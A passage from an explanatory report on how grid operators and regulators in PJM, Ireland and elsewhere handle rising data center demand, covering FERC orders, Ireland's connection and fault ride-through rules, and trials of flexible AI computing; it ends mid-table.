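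The co-location orders survived a similar dispute about authority because they define transmission services and let customers choose among them. A co-located site that takes interim service has agreed to reduce its demand before an emergency. The August plan would have applied the same condition to any new large site that did not bring capacity, whether or not the site agreed.

FERC accepted two parts of the filing: the 50 MW definition of a large load and a registry of such sites, effective October 12. PJM planned for the registry to record each site's size, location, opening date and backup generation. This information should improve forecasts and show PJM how much demand it could ask utilities to reduce, but the registry does not oblige any site to respond. PJM can file a revised plan.

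### What the states can do instead

States can put the same condition into retail service. A utility commission could require new data centers to reduce demand before other customers, as Texas did by law for forced outages, or offer them cheaper service if they agree to do so. PJM said it would help develop model terms for state commissions.

PJM serves all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia, so curtailment terms could vary across the region. A company might build in the state with the weakest terms, where its data center would keep running while those in a stricter state shut down to support the same regional grid. Local terms matter most when transmission is the bottleneck, so Virginia's regulators have the most direct influence over the data center cluster that disconnected in July.

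State control has one advantage over PJM's plan. A commission that sets a data center's retail price can lower it in return for the right to interrupt supply, while PJM had to leave much of the payment to someone else.

### Who pays for the missing capacity

Even if states adopt curtailment terms, PJM will need more generation. Its second proposal from July, the backstop purchase, would offer new power plants longer contracts than the regular auction does. PJM planned to take offers starting September 30, but on September 29 FERC suspended the purchase until February 28, 2027 and opened a hearing on who should pay. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

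The commissioners did accept the basic design of the backstop purchase, including an average price limit of $555 per megawatt per day. Gayed cites a simulation in which July's ordinary auction, without its price cap, cleared at $554.72. The backstop could therefore pay new plants about what all sellers would have received in an uncapped auction.

Generators see this as evidence that the cap is part of the problem, because it held the price at $325 and little new generation appeared. They also had reason to dislike PJM's plan to leave new data centers out of the auction, since lower demand tends to lower the price. Gayed counts existing generators as the first winners from FERC's decision.

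Customers have an equally clear argument for the cap. The July auction cost them $16.4 billion, and by one estimate it would have cost nearly $30 billion without the cap. Most of the increase would have gone to existing plants. Higher prices also cannot bring new plants online quickly, because turbines, permits and grid connections take years. A targeted purchase avoids some of that expense by paying the higher price only for new supply, but regulators have to decide whether data centers or all customers should pay for it.

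The amount PJM needs to buy is also in doubt. The original target was 6,800 MW, close to the shortfall in the July auction. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that utilities then reduced their forecasts of large loads, and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated the purchase could shrink to 630 MW. PJM came close to committing customers to ten times as much generation as they needed, if the new forecasts are right. But if utilities have cut their forecasts too far, PJM will face the shortage again with less time to fix it.

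This uncertainty gives each side a reason to want the other to commit first. Households do not want to pay for power plants built for data centers that never arrive, and data center companies do not want to finance capacity years ahead and then wait for a connection. Requiring data centers to bring their own capacity protects households against speculative projects, but it favors the few companies rich enough to sign a 20-year contract for a nuclear plant.

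### FERC's orders to six grid operators

According to White & Case, the Department of Energy asked FERC in October 2025 to consider standard national rules for connecting loads of 20 MW or more, arguing that FERC has jurisdiction when a large load connects directly to the interstate transmission system. This was a broad claim because states have traditionally handled customer connections.

FERC responded on June 18, 2026, the day of its co-location rehearing order, by telling the six grid operators whose markets it regulates to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. The six are PJM, MISO, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), and the operators for California, New York and New England. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, say the orders stopped short of what the administration wanted but kept the operators on a "short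 leash".

In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) cited the need to serve a continuing influx of large loads while keeping power reliable and affordable. Each operator had 30 days to report whether it had enough generation for existing and new large loads, and 60 days to respond about its rules.

*FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states criticized the order to PJM for not addressing who pays for the network upgrades that data centers require. Curtailing a data center can reduce the need for new power plants, but other electricity customers may still share the cost of the lines that serve it on normal days.

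The operators filed their proposed reforms in November. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM wanted to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a one-year review. PJM has traditionally studied them separately, although a new plant near a new data center can reduce the upgrades that either would need alone. Other proposals focused on flexible demand, requirements for large loads to bring capacity, and clearer accounts of costs.

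PJM had cited SPP's Conditional High Impact Large Load Service as a model for its August plan. SPP runs the grid across much of the central United States. The service lets a utility supply a large site with power that SPP may interrupt, until the utility has arranged enough generation, finished the necessary lines, or both. The site can then move to firm service.

| | PJM's interim network service | PJM's rejected August plan | SPP's conditional service |
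|---|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Lines and substations | New generation | Generation, lines or both |
| How a site comes under it | The customer chooses it | PJM applies it to new large loads without enough new capacity | The utility serving the site requests it |
| How the site leaves it | The upgrades enter service | New capacity wins a place at auction, or the site receives backstop capacity | The utility secures firm resources and any upgrades |

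The SPP service covers more situations than either PJM version. It also fits more easily within FERC's authority, because the customer is the utility, which takes transmission service on the site's behalf. SPP has no capacity auction like PJM's, and its utilities are responsible for arranging their own generation, so SPP can identify who has to fix the problem if a data center's utility is short of generation. This is harder in much of PJM's region, where a data center may buy power from one company, use another's wires and rely on capacity that PJM bought for everyone.

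The existence of SPP's service does not prove that such curtailments work, because SPP would still need to reach a site in time and the site's generators or software would need to respond.

### Amazon and PacifiCorp

A promise of firm service does not guarantee when the power will arrive. In late 2025, Amazon complained to Oregon's utility commission that PacifiCorp, a utility with customers in six western states, had failed to supply four Amazon data center campuses. Amazon said that one campus had received too little power and another none, and that PacifiCorp had refused to complete its own standard contracting process for the other two.

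The complaint was based on a utility's traditional duty to serve customers in its territory. Data center companies similarly argue in PJM that customers who sign the usual contracts and pay the usual charges should receive the usual service. For a company that has already built its server halls, a year's delay can cost far more than a few hours of curtailment.

Utilities reply in such disputes that they cannot safely connect a load before the lines and generation exist, and that building early could leave other customers paying if the load never appears. Oregon lawmakers had acted on the second concern in 2025 by requiring a separate rate class for very large electricity users. An interruptible connection could have been a compromise if PacifiCorp was short of power only at peak demand, but it would not have helped a campus whose lines were unfinished.

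## Ireland: new data centers must bring their own supply

PJM proposed that new data centers either bring generation or be the first to cut their demand. In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), went further and required large new data centers to provide generation or storage as a condition of connecting. By then, data centers were using more electricity than all the homes in Ireland's towns and cities.

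Data centers used 23 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5 percent in 2015, according to the CSO, the national statistics office. They used 7,663 gigawatt-hours, 10 percent more than in 2024, while consumption by all other customers rose 2 percent. Data centers account for about three quarters of the growth in Irish consumption since 2015. A parliamentary committee heard in September 2026 that their share could reach about 35 percent by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026).

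Ireland and Northern Ireland share one small 50 Hz grid, run by two transmission operators, EirGrid in the Republic and SONI in the North. Their *Large Demand Facility Fault Ride-Through Issue and Proposed Solutions* (2025) reports a peak demand of 7,502 MW in January 2025 and a minimum of 3,095 MW the summer before. Three direct-current cables carry power to and from Great Britain, but they do not synchronize the island's grid with Britain's. As in Texas, the grid has to absorb a sudden surplus of power largely by itself.

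### How new connections around Dublin stalled

Most of Ireland's data centers are around Dublin. According to EirGrid documents quoted by RTÉ, the national broadcaster, the capacity of a new substation at Castlebaggot, west of the city, was "exhausted by data centres before it was completed".

In 2021, the CRU considered a formal moratorium on new connections but rejected it as contrary to government policy, according to the law firm Philip Lee. On November 23, it instead directed EirGrid and the distribution operator, ESB Networks, to assess each application against set criteria. According to a parliamentary answer (Oireachtas, 2024), the operators had to consider whether the site was in a constrained part of the network, whether it could bring its own generation or storage at least equal to its demand, and whether it could reduce its consumption on request, using that equipment or by other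 means.

RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium* reports that just before Christmas EirGrid began telling developers it would not connect new sites in the Dublin area until at least 2028. The direction itself contained no ban, but a legal briefing, Mondaq's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, calls the result a "de facto" moratorium.

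Data centers' consumption still grew 91 percent between 2021 and 2025, because sites with existing contracts kept adding servers. In late 2025, data centers and other new technology sites held contracts for about 2,000 MW on the transmission network, but data centers had never drawn more than about 800 MW in total. A halt to new connections can therefore take many years to slow demand growth.

Some developers looked beyond Dublin. One US company chose County Mayo, in the west, because of the constraints around the capital, but lost its planning permission on climate grounds in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026). Moving may not solve the grid problem either, as a paper quoted in The Irish Times (2026) warns that data centers outside Dublin would "very likely create a constrained region wherever they seek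 to connect".

### What a new site must provide

The CRU's new policy, published on December 12, 2025, replaced the 2021 direction for new applications. Its strictest terms apply to data centers allowed to draw at least 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW) from the grid, a limit known as maximum import capacity. EirGrid's *Data Centre Technical Assessment* (2026) sets out four tests.

| Test | What the applicant must show |
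|---|---|
| Dispatchable supply | Generation or storage on or near the site that can run on request and matches the site's full import capacity |
| Renewable supply | Additional renewable electricity from within the Republic equal to at least 80 percent of annual demand |
| Location | A connection that does not require new grid infrastructure to keep the area within its limits |
| Stability | Models showing how the site responds to faults, and a profile of any regular swings in its demand |

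EirGrid will end an application that fails the renewable, location or stability test. It cites oscillating demand from AI data centers abroad as one reason for the stability test.

The generation must have its own grid connection and meter and sell into the all-island wholesale market, rather than serve only as backup, according to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*. The data center cannot start up or increase its demand until the matching supply is in place, according to the energy company GridBeyond. If the plant later performs badly, the network operators can reduce the data center's import capacity or make its connection non-firm.

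In return, a site that complies is exempt from mandatory demand curtailment, under which the operator orders large customers to use less, but the site can still lose power in emergency load shedding. The February 2025 draft of the policy also included a requirement to report emissions and renewable energy use, according to Mondaq's *CRU proposed decision paper on large energy users*.

EirGrid's example of a data center running steadily at 100 MW shows how much a developer might have to build. The site uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, so it needs about 701 from renewables. A wind farm that averages 40 percent of its maximum output would need a capacity of

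701,000 MWh ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.4) ≈ 200 MW

A solar farm averaging 20 percent of its capacity would need 400 MW. If grid limits cut the farm's output by 7 percent, the developer would need about 430 MW. EirGrid calls these output figures very optimistic, so a real project would probably need more. The data center has six years from the date it is first energized to reach 80 percent, according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026).

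The dispatchable supply comes on top of that. EirGrid counts only part of each plant's capacity, to allow for breakdowns and other limits. Storage can make the local network problem worse, because it has to recharge. If the 100 MW site relied on 300 MW of storage, the two together could draw 400 MW for a long time.

A data center cannot connect in a congested part of the network just by building a power plant. EirGrid will not count the plant as a remedy for lines that would be overloaded in normal conditions or after a single failure, because the plant would then have to run whether or not the market needed it. EirGrid may count the plant during some maintenance outages when there is no wind or sun. It counts planned grid upgrades only if it expects them within three years.

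### Five faults, and a growing loss of load

The supply requirement addresses shortages, but it does not stop a data center from switching to its batteries when voltage dips. EirGrid's *Fault Ride Through / Active Power Recovery / Rate of Change of Frequency* (2026) lists five such events.

| Date | Location of fault | Data center demand lost | Share of all data center demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 7, 2022 | Limerick | 74 MW | 16% |
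| December 13, 2022 | Dublin | 204 MW | 34% |
| January 26, 2025 | Dublin (Poolbeg) | 321 MW | 44% |
| May 8, 2025 | Dublin | 387 MW | 52% |
| June 6, 2026 | Dublin (Poolbeg) | 480 MW | 52% |

The two Poolbeg events are the most directly comparable because both began with a reactor fault at the same station. The second occurred about 16 months after the first and removed 50% more demand.

These losses are small next to the 3,800 MW that left the Virginia grid in July 2026, but the Irish grid is also much smaller. A loss of 480 MW is 6 percent of its record peak and 16 percent of its 2024 minimum, while the Virginia transfer was 3.8 percent of PJM's demand that morning. Distance from a fault also gives less protection in Ireland, because a fault on a major line usually causes a voltage dip across the whole island.

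All five were single-phase faults, and EirGrid kept the system secure each time. Using models of the individual sites, EirGrid estimates that some more severe faults would remove 90 percent of data center demand. That demand reached about 1,000 MW in June 2026, so such a fault could have removed about 900 MW, the largest loss EirGrid allows. Sargent (2026) reports in *Data centre power demand hits 1,000MW blackout risk safety threshold* that documents released under freedom of information law confirm the June peak.

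The limit equals 12 percent of peak demand, compared with 3 to 4 percent in Texas. Even a loss within the limit would move the Irish frequency quickly. A rough formula for how fast it starts to rise is

rate = lost demand × normal frequency / (2 × inertia)

EirGrid used to keep at least 23,000 megawatt-seconds of inertia on the system. A loss of 900 MW would then have raised the frequency by

900 × 50 / (2 × 23,000) ≈ 0.98 Hz per second

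The operating standard is 1 Hz per second. EirGrid has since raised the minimum to 28,000, which lowers the result to 0.80 Hz per second. Its detailed simulations of a larger loss gave rates up to 30 percent below those from this formula, so the true margin is probably wider. If the frequency rises too far or too fast, other generators and customers may also disconnect. The CRU warns in *Grid Code Modification MPID 345 and Compliance and Derogation Framework* that the resulting outages could be beyond EirGrid's control.

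### Running the grid around the next fault

On a large interconnection, poor ride-through has little effect until a fault happens, but EirGrid has to prepare every day for data centers to disconnect. It restricts exports to Great Britain because one fault could cut off both an exporting cable and the data centers. It limits how fast batteries may charge and keeps them no more than 85 percent full so that they can absorb surplus power. It has also postponed a trial that would have let wind, solar and imports over the cables supply a larger share of the island's power.

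These measures raise electricity costs for all customers. They also waste some wind power, since Ireland tends to export when the wind is strong.

EirGrid can also order data centers to reduce their demand so that a fault cannot remove more than 900 MW. It issued the procedure to customers on June 30, 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Energy update new requirements for transmission connected demand facilities*. Most curtailment disputes in Texas and PJM concern shortages, but an Irish data center could have to cut back when power is plentiful, only because too many sites like it are running. EirGrid does not appear to have published how often it has given such an order.

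After disconnecting, Irish data centers return to the grid automatically over about a minute, much faster than those in Virginia. If EirGrid's emergency scheme has meanwhile tripped wind farms to reduce the surplus, the returning demand could cause a shortage. EirGrid is considering whether to coordinate a slower return.

### A ride-through rule for existing sites

On April 1, 2026, EirGrid asked the CRU to approve a ride-through rule for all large customers connected to the transmission network. SONI's *SPID 03_2025 Large Demand Customers* (2026), the parallel proposal for Northern Ireland, would require a site to return to 90 percent of its earlier demand within half a second of the voltage recovering. Texas allows two seconds unless the site uses a fast transfer scheme.

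The CRU has since approved EirGrid's rule, according to Mondaq's *Ireland*. The rule exempts data centers that cannot yet comply for two years, after which they must ride through faults, according to The Irish Times' *Fear of electricity blackouts in Ireland prompts new protocols for data centres* (2026). Texas, by contrast, exempts most of its existing sites indefinitely.

The proposed conditions for the exemption include a compliance plan within three months and quarterly progress reports, according to Philip Lee's *CRU Seeks Further Representations on Data Centre Fault Ride Through Rules* (2026). Each site would also have to keep its demand under a threshold, which EirGrid proposed to base on the site's highest monthly average in 2025, with a small allowance for brief peaks. A site whose demand has grown since then would have to reduce it or comply with the fault ride-through rules, while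 a compliant site could use its full contracted capacity. This would give owners a commercial reason to upgrade, which the Virginia sites lacked.

The Electricity Association of Ireland, a trade body, accepts the need for a resilient grid but raised concerns about the plan in *Proposed Fault Ride-Through Requirements for LEUs*. EirGrid also examined whether equipment on the grid could achieve the same result. It simulated data centers using all 2,000 MW of their contracted capacity when a fault removes 1,800 MW of that demand and a 500 MW export. Keeping the system within its limits, with almost no forced disconnection of generators, would require more than two and a half times the earlier minimum inertia and about 2,100 MW of extra batteries that respond at twice the standard speed.

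The study makes a strong case that grid equipment alone will not be enough. But it assumed that no data center could ride through a grid disturbance, so it does not show the cheapest mix of grid equipment and data center upgrades.

### Gas plants, climate law and the courts

Climate groups object to the supply requirement because a developer can meet it with a gas-fired plant. Three environmental groups challenged the policy in the High Court, where the hearing began on November 17, 2026 (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy*, 2026). The CRU denied breaching climate law and argued that its primary role is to protect security of supply (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

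The 80 percent requirement only partly addresses the objection. It applies to annual totals, so a data center can meet it and still depend on gas on a calm night. The six-year transition also allows higher emissions at first. The new plants' emissions will depend on how often they are dispatched in the market.

Gas supply is also limited. The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026) reports that the CRU calculated that 17 planned data centers would need as much gas as six large power stations, and warned that Ireland would struggle to find enough in extreme cold. The article, dated September 7, described cheaper gas for data centers that accept possible interruptions, but the regulator ruled out reduced prices three weeks later (Ní Aodha, 2026, *Reduced gas prices for data centres ruled out by energy regulator*). If gas ran short in a cold spell, the plants meant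 to secure the electricity supply could stop when most needed, unless they had another fuel. EirGrid therefore asks applicants about their fuel arrangements and any limits on running hours.

Developers' lawyers have a narrower complaint about the renewable requirement. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules* notes that EirGrid may refuse to count a wind or solar project as new if the project got its grid connection through an older process, even if it has no buyer for its power.

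### What has connected so far

Neither EirGrid nor the CRU appears to have published any connection offers or refusals under the new policy. EirGrid issued its application process only on May 20, 2026. An offer can take up to 18 months when a data center and its power plant apply together, according to EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy V3* (2026). A developer that applied on the first day might wait until November 2027. EirGrid is still assessing older applications under the 2021 direction.

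In October 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal against planning permission for a data center near Ennis, in County Clare, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis* (2026). The permission does not guarantee the data center a grid connection.

Over the next few years, most demand growth will probably come from sites that signed their contracts before the policy existed and do not have to bring generation. The ride-through rule does apply to the sites among these that connect to the transmission network, so it is likely to affect the grid sooner than the generation requirement.

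## Flexible computing: the Phoenix trial and utility contracts

A data center can also cut its demand by computing less. Unlike switching to backup generators, this requires no fuel or air permit. In May 2025, the startup Emerald AI and its partners cut the power use of a small AI cluster in Phoenix by a quarter for three hours. By March 2026, Google had signed utility contracts for 1,000 MW of reductions. The public record does not yet show how many megawatts a large AI site can cut in a real emergency.

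### How software lowers power

The gentlest method is a power cap. The software sets a limit in watts for each GPU, and the chip lowers its clock speed and voltage to stay under it. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to its frequency times the square of its voltage, so if both fall by 10 percent, that power falls to

0.9 × 0.9² ≈ 0.73

of its earlier level. The chip loses 10 percent of its speed and saves 27 percent of its switching power. Actual savings are smaller because some of a chip's power does not depend on its clock, and because the voltage has a minimum. Below that point, a tighter cap costs about as much speed as it saves power.

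In *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) measured how power caps affected job speed on Nvidia A100 chips rated at 400 watts. Jobs slowed slightly under caps near 400 watts and much more under lower ones. Under mid-range caps, training a model from scratch slowed more than fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or inference.

Pausing a job saves more power. A training job writes a checkpoint, stops, and later resumes from the saved state. The software can also restart the job on fewer GPUs. Saving and reloading the model takes time in both cases, but the delay matters little if the run lasts for weeks and interruptions are rare.

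Data centers can delay jobs that have not started. Google has postponed non-urgent work, such as processing YouTube videos, to help grid operators in Belgium and Taiwan, according to its *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids*.

Finally, the work can move to another site. This suits inference, because each query is small and any site with a copy of the model can answer it. A large training run is much harder to move, since it needs an equally large idle cluster elsewhere.

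How much delay a job can tolerate depends on its user as well as its type. For the Phoenix trial, the researchers sorted jobs into four classes:

| Class | Slowdown allowed, averaged over 3 to 6 hours | Jobs given this class in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None | Inference that has to respond at full speed |
| Flex 1 | Up to 10% | Some inference |
| Flex 2 | Up to 25% | Fine-tuning, some inference |
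| Flex 3 | Up to 50% | Training, fine-tuning, some inference |

A Flex 3 job that runs at half speed for three hours finishes an hour and a half late. For a 30-day training run, that is a delay of 0.2 percent.

### The Phoenix trial

The trial used 256 GPUs in a commercial Oracle data center. Emerald AI supplied the control software, Conductor, and worked with Oracle, Nvidia, the local utility Salt River Project and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). The researchers assembled four mixes of jobs from openly available models and datasets. Training and fine-tuning made up between 50 and 90 percent of each mix. Before the tests, the researchers measured how each job's speed changed with its power.

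The utilities required the cluster to cut its power by 25 percent from its average level over 15 minutes, hold the reduction for three hours and return over another 15 minutes. It also had to stay below its earlier level afterward, so that delayed work did not cause a new peak. The researchers ran this test on May 1, 2025, during peak demand on the Arizona Public Service system, and on May 3, during Salt River Project's peak. Conductor met the requirements both times. On May 1 it paused jobs and moved others to fewer GPUs, and on May 3 it combined pauses with power caps.

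Another test simulated a California emergency from August 2020. The cluster cut its power use by 15 percent, then by another 10 percent when the emergency got worse.

The whole trial included 212 jobs in 33 experiments, each lasting three to six hours. Conductor met every power target, and no job slowed by more than its class allowed. Some classes allowed large slowdowns, so the reductions may still have affected performance.

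The researchers also compared ways to divide the power cuts among jobs. A "greedy" policy took power from the most flexible jobs first, while a "fair" policy spread the slowdown in proportion to what each job could tolerate. Capping power under the fair policy gave the best average speed, while pausing jobs under the greedy policy disturbed the fewest.

The share of protected work limits what any policy can do. In one of the four mixes, 14 of the 32 servers ran Flex 0 jobs. If every server draws the same power, a 25 percent cut for the whole cluster means the other 18 must cut theirs by

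0.25 × 32 / 18 ≈ 44 percent

If three quarters of a site's servers ran protected jobs, the rest would have to shut down completely to achieve the same cut.

### From 256 processors to a gigawatt

At 400 watts each, 256 GPUs draw about 102 kilowatts, so the Phoenix reduction was at most about 26 kilowatts. A gigawatt site draws roughly 10,000 times as much power as the cluster. The trial is good evidence that software can slow real AI jobs on ordinary hardware and predict the resulting power draw, with a typical error of 4.5 percent, but the results could differ at a large site in several ways.

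The researchers measured power at the GPUs, but a utility cares about the power at the site's meter. The power used by other processors, networking equipment and cooling fans may not fall in proportion. If GPUs account for 70 percent of a site's demand and nothing else falls, a 25 percent cut at the GPUs lowers the site's demand by only 17.5 percent.

The largest jobs in the trial used 64 GPUs each, so Conductor could always choose among several jobs. A site built to train one large model may have only one important job. The GPUs on that job work in lockstep, so capping power to a few slows the rest, and the operator has to slow or stop the whole run. This can still cut power use by a large amount, but the software can't protect urgent work by taking power from less urgent work.

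The speed of a cut in demand also matters more at full size. A 1,000 MW site that followed the Phoenix schedule, cutting its demand by 25 percent over 15 minutes, would shed about 17 MW a minute. That would be too fast for Alberta's grid operator, which limits large loads to 10 MW a minute, but acceptable to Denmark's, which allows up to 60, according to figures reported by Song and colleagues.

The 2026 *Nature Energy* paper on the trial names no source of funding. Ten of its 15 authors worked for Emerald AI, which sells the software, and the others for Nvidia, Salt River Project and EPRI. Nvidia is also an investor in Emerald AI, which raised another $150 million in August 2026, as Dina (2026) reports in *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down*. The paper calls for larger tests with measurements from a full data center.

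### London, and from Virginia to Chicago

The Phoenix trial was part of DCFlex, an EPRI program that brings together utilities, grid operators and data center companies. According to Enlit's *AI demonstrates data centre demand management*, the program is meant to show how data centers can support the grid and to give the parties a common understanding of flexibility. Two later DCFlex tests addressed some of the gaps Phoenix left.

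The first took place in December 2025 at a new London data center owned by the cloud company Nebius. The cluster had 96 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra GPUs and drew 130 kilowatts. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius' *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026) reports that EPRI and National Grid, which owns the transmission network in England and Wales, sent the cluster 22 requests over five days, some without warning. Conductor had no advance information about which jobs would start or finish during a request. The researchers checked its results against power meters on the racks.

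| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Immediate cut, modeled on a 2019 loss of generation | 30% in under 40 seconds |
| Larger immediate cut | 40% in about a minute |
| Long reduction | 10% for ten hours |
| Replay of a surge in household demand after a televised football match | Power fell as the simulated demand rose |
| Carbon signal | Power changed every five minutes to follow the grid's emissions |

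The cluster met all of the more than 200 power targets in these requests. During the ten-hour reduction, the highest-priority jobs ran at 98.8 percent of their normal speed.

The report compares the 40-second response to that of industrial batteries, which is generous because grid batteries can respond in about a second. In the 2019 event, Britain lost 1,380 MW of generation within seconds. A 40-second response could help the grid recover from such a loss, but the initial drop in frequency would be over before most of the reduction in demand took effect.

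The second test, described in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026), moved inference between two Oracle clusters with 80 GPUs each, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. The researchers capped every GPU in Ashburn at 375 watts, with a 15-minute ramp and a three-hour hold. A program that distributes incoming queries detected the slowdown in Ashburn and sent more queries to Chicago. Power in Chicago rose by 3.1 kilowatts, about 5 percent of that cluster's 60 kilowatts. In Ashburn, users would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer.

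The queries came from a benchmarking tool, although the paper's introduction calls them "live inference traffic". Real traffic would be less regular, and some customers do not allow their data to leave a region.

Both cities are on PJM's grid, so moving a query from one to the other does little to reduce PJM's total demand. It can still relieve a local bottleneck, like the one around Northern Virginia in the July 2026 heat wave, because the query then uses power generated near Chicago and adds no load to the lines that are already full.

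None of these trials reached commercial scale. According to the London report, "130 kW is a pilot", while the market needs hundreds of megawatts. Emerald AI, EPRI, Nvidia, PJM and the developer Digital Realty planned the next step for 2026 at Aurora, a site of nearly 100 MW in Virginia. At that size, the software also has to coordinate cooling across thousands of GPUs. The partners do not appear to have published results from Aurora.

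The London trial also had backers with a stake in the outcome. Emerald AI's chief executive named National Grid and Nvidia among the company's supporters in an interview with Cleaning Up (2026). National Grid pays for its DCFlex membership through an innovation allowance from the British energy regulator, according to National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*.

### Google's contracts

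Google has the most experience with flexible computing at full-size data centers. In a 2024 report, the Department of Energy found no US data centers other than Google's that adjusted their operation to the needs of the grid, according to Canary Media's *Google’s new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid*. That year, Google reduced the power used by its machine-learning work during three grid events for the Omaha Public Power District.

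In August 2025, Google announced its first two contracts that target machine learning, with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority. In *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, Terrell (2026), who leads Google's work on advanced energy, adds Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy and puts the total at 1,000 MW, but does not break the figure down by utility. Some of the contracts are meant to help new data centers connect sooner, so part of the 1,000 MW may depend on sites that are not yet running.

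The contracts let Google limit or shift "a portion" of its machine-learning work. Google says it can offer this only at certain locations. It also says that high reliability is necessary for services such as Search and Maps, and for cloud customers in fields such as healthcare.

The Indiana contract is the best documented because state regulators had to approve it. It covers a data center in Fort Wayne that Google began operating after the utility energized the site in November 2024. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026) describes two programs for reducing demand. One is tailored to the site and starts in a specified year, with compliance requirements that tighten gradually over the first year. The other is an emergency program under PJM's rules, available from the start of the contract. Google receives credits for taking part and faces charges if it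 fails to reduce its demand. It may not sell the same flexibility through another company.

The utility initially redacted the size of the load, the length of the contract and the details of Google's obligations, but later released more of the text. Dan Mellinger, an engineer who testified for a consumer group, said that Google had to curtail only a small percentage of the site's load. Even during a reduction, the data center would therefore add substantially to the utility's peak. Mellinger also considered the penalties modest compared with what the utility could owe in PJM's market, but called the program more robust than the utility's existing ones.

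The state's consumer advocate asked the utility to report how often and for how many hours it interrupted Google. The utility agreed to do so only confidentially. The commission approved the contract on April 29, 2026 (Burke, 2026, *Regulators Approve Google, I&M Deal Tied To Fort Wayne Data Center*).

Such secrecy is common. Fortune's *over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026) notes that the terms of data centers' agreements with utilities are often unavailable to the public. There may be good commercial reasons for this, but it prevents grid planners elsewhere from learning from the results.

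Few public accounts describe utilities or grid operators actually calling on data centers to cut demand. E&E News' *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* reports that Google reduced demand at an Oklahoma data center during Winter Storm Fern after a request from the Grand River Dam Authority, a state-owned utility. ERCOT's chairman, Bill Flores, told reporters that some Texas data centers and cryptocurrency miners voluntarily cut their power use during the same storm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026). Neither article establishes how many megawatts of AI computing stopped, or for how long.

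*Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reports that companies and utilities also lack common operating guidelines for flexible sites. In September 2026, Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia founded the AI Energy Management Alliance to help such sites connect faster. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) counts batteries and on-site generation as sources of flexibility alongside workload control, so a data center can be flexible without slowing its computers.

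### What PJM's paid customers delivered

PJM has a much longer record with other customers who are paid to reduce demand, and their test results have been a poor guide to how they perform in real events. According to PJM figures cited in a June 26 order (FERC, 2026), these customers delivered 103 percent of their committed reduction in tests for the 2024–25 delivery year, but 67 percent when PJM called on them in the summer of 2025.

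PJM had expected some shortfall and counted on less than the full commitment. Measured against this discounted amount, performance was 83 percent. The two percentages imply a discount of about a fifth:

0.67 / 0.83 ≈ 0.81

For every 100 MW that customers had promised, PJM was relying on about 81 MW and received 67.

Under the existing rules, customers faced penalties only if they failed a test or fell short during the most serious emergencies, which PJM calls performance assessment intervals. FERC accepted a new charge for falling short in lesser emergencies, equal to half the usual penalty rate for each megawatt a customer fails to deliver. The money goes first to customers who delivered more than they promised. If the group as a whole fell short, the rest goes to the electricity suppliers who paid for the missing reductions.

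A customer's total penalties for a year cannot exceed one and a half times the auction price of its commitment. A real event can replace the annual test. The charge takes effect in the 2028–29 delivery year, so it did not affect the emergencies of 2026.

The figures cover factories, shops and other customers, and the order does not discuss data centers. Software may well be more dependable than a factory manager who has to stop a production line, but Phoenix and London were tests run by companies that wanted them to succeed. A utility that plans to rely on flexible computing should therefore count what sites deliver in unannounced events, measured at the site's meter.

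### Duke's estimate of room on the grid

The case for flexible data centers often starts from *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 study by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University. Planners build the grid to meet the highest hour of demand, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. The study uses hourly demand records to estimate how much constant new load each region could add if that load cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the peak the grid was built to serve.

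Suppose a region with a peak demand of 100 GW adds 10 GW of data centers, and total demand must stay within 100 GW. The data centers can run at full power whenever other demand is below 90 GW. When other demand reaches 93 GW, they must cut their use by 3 GW. If other demand is above 90 GW for 73 hours a year, by an average of 3 GW, the data centers must cut their use by 219 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over the year. They would use 87,600 GWh at full power all year, so the curtailment rate is 0.25 percent.

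Song and colleagues report that, at that rate, the study found room for 76 GW of new load across the country, or 10 percent of the current peak. Each curtailment would last 1.7 hours on average. Higher rates would make room for more load.

A rate of 0.25 percent sounds like a few hours a year, but it measures energy. A year has 8,760 hours, so the rate corresponds to

0.0025 × 8,760 = 21.9 hours

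with the data center completely off. If it cuts only part of its demand, the same rate covers more hours:

| Reduction each time | Hours a year at a 0.25% rate |
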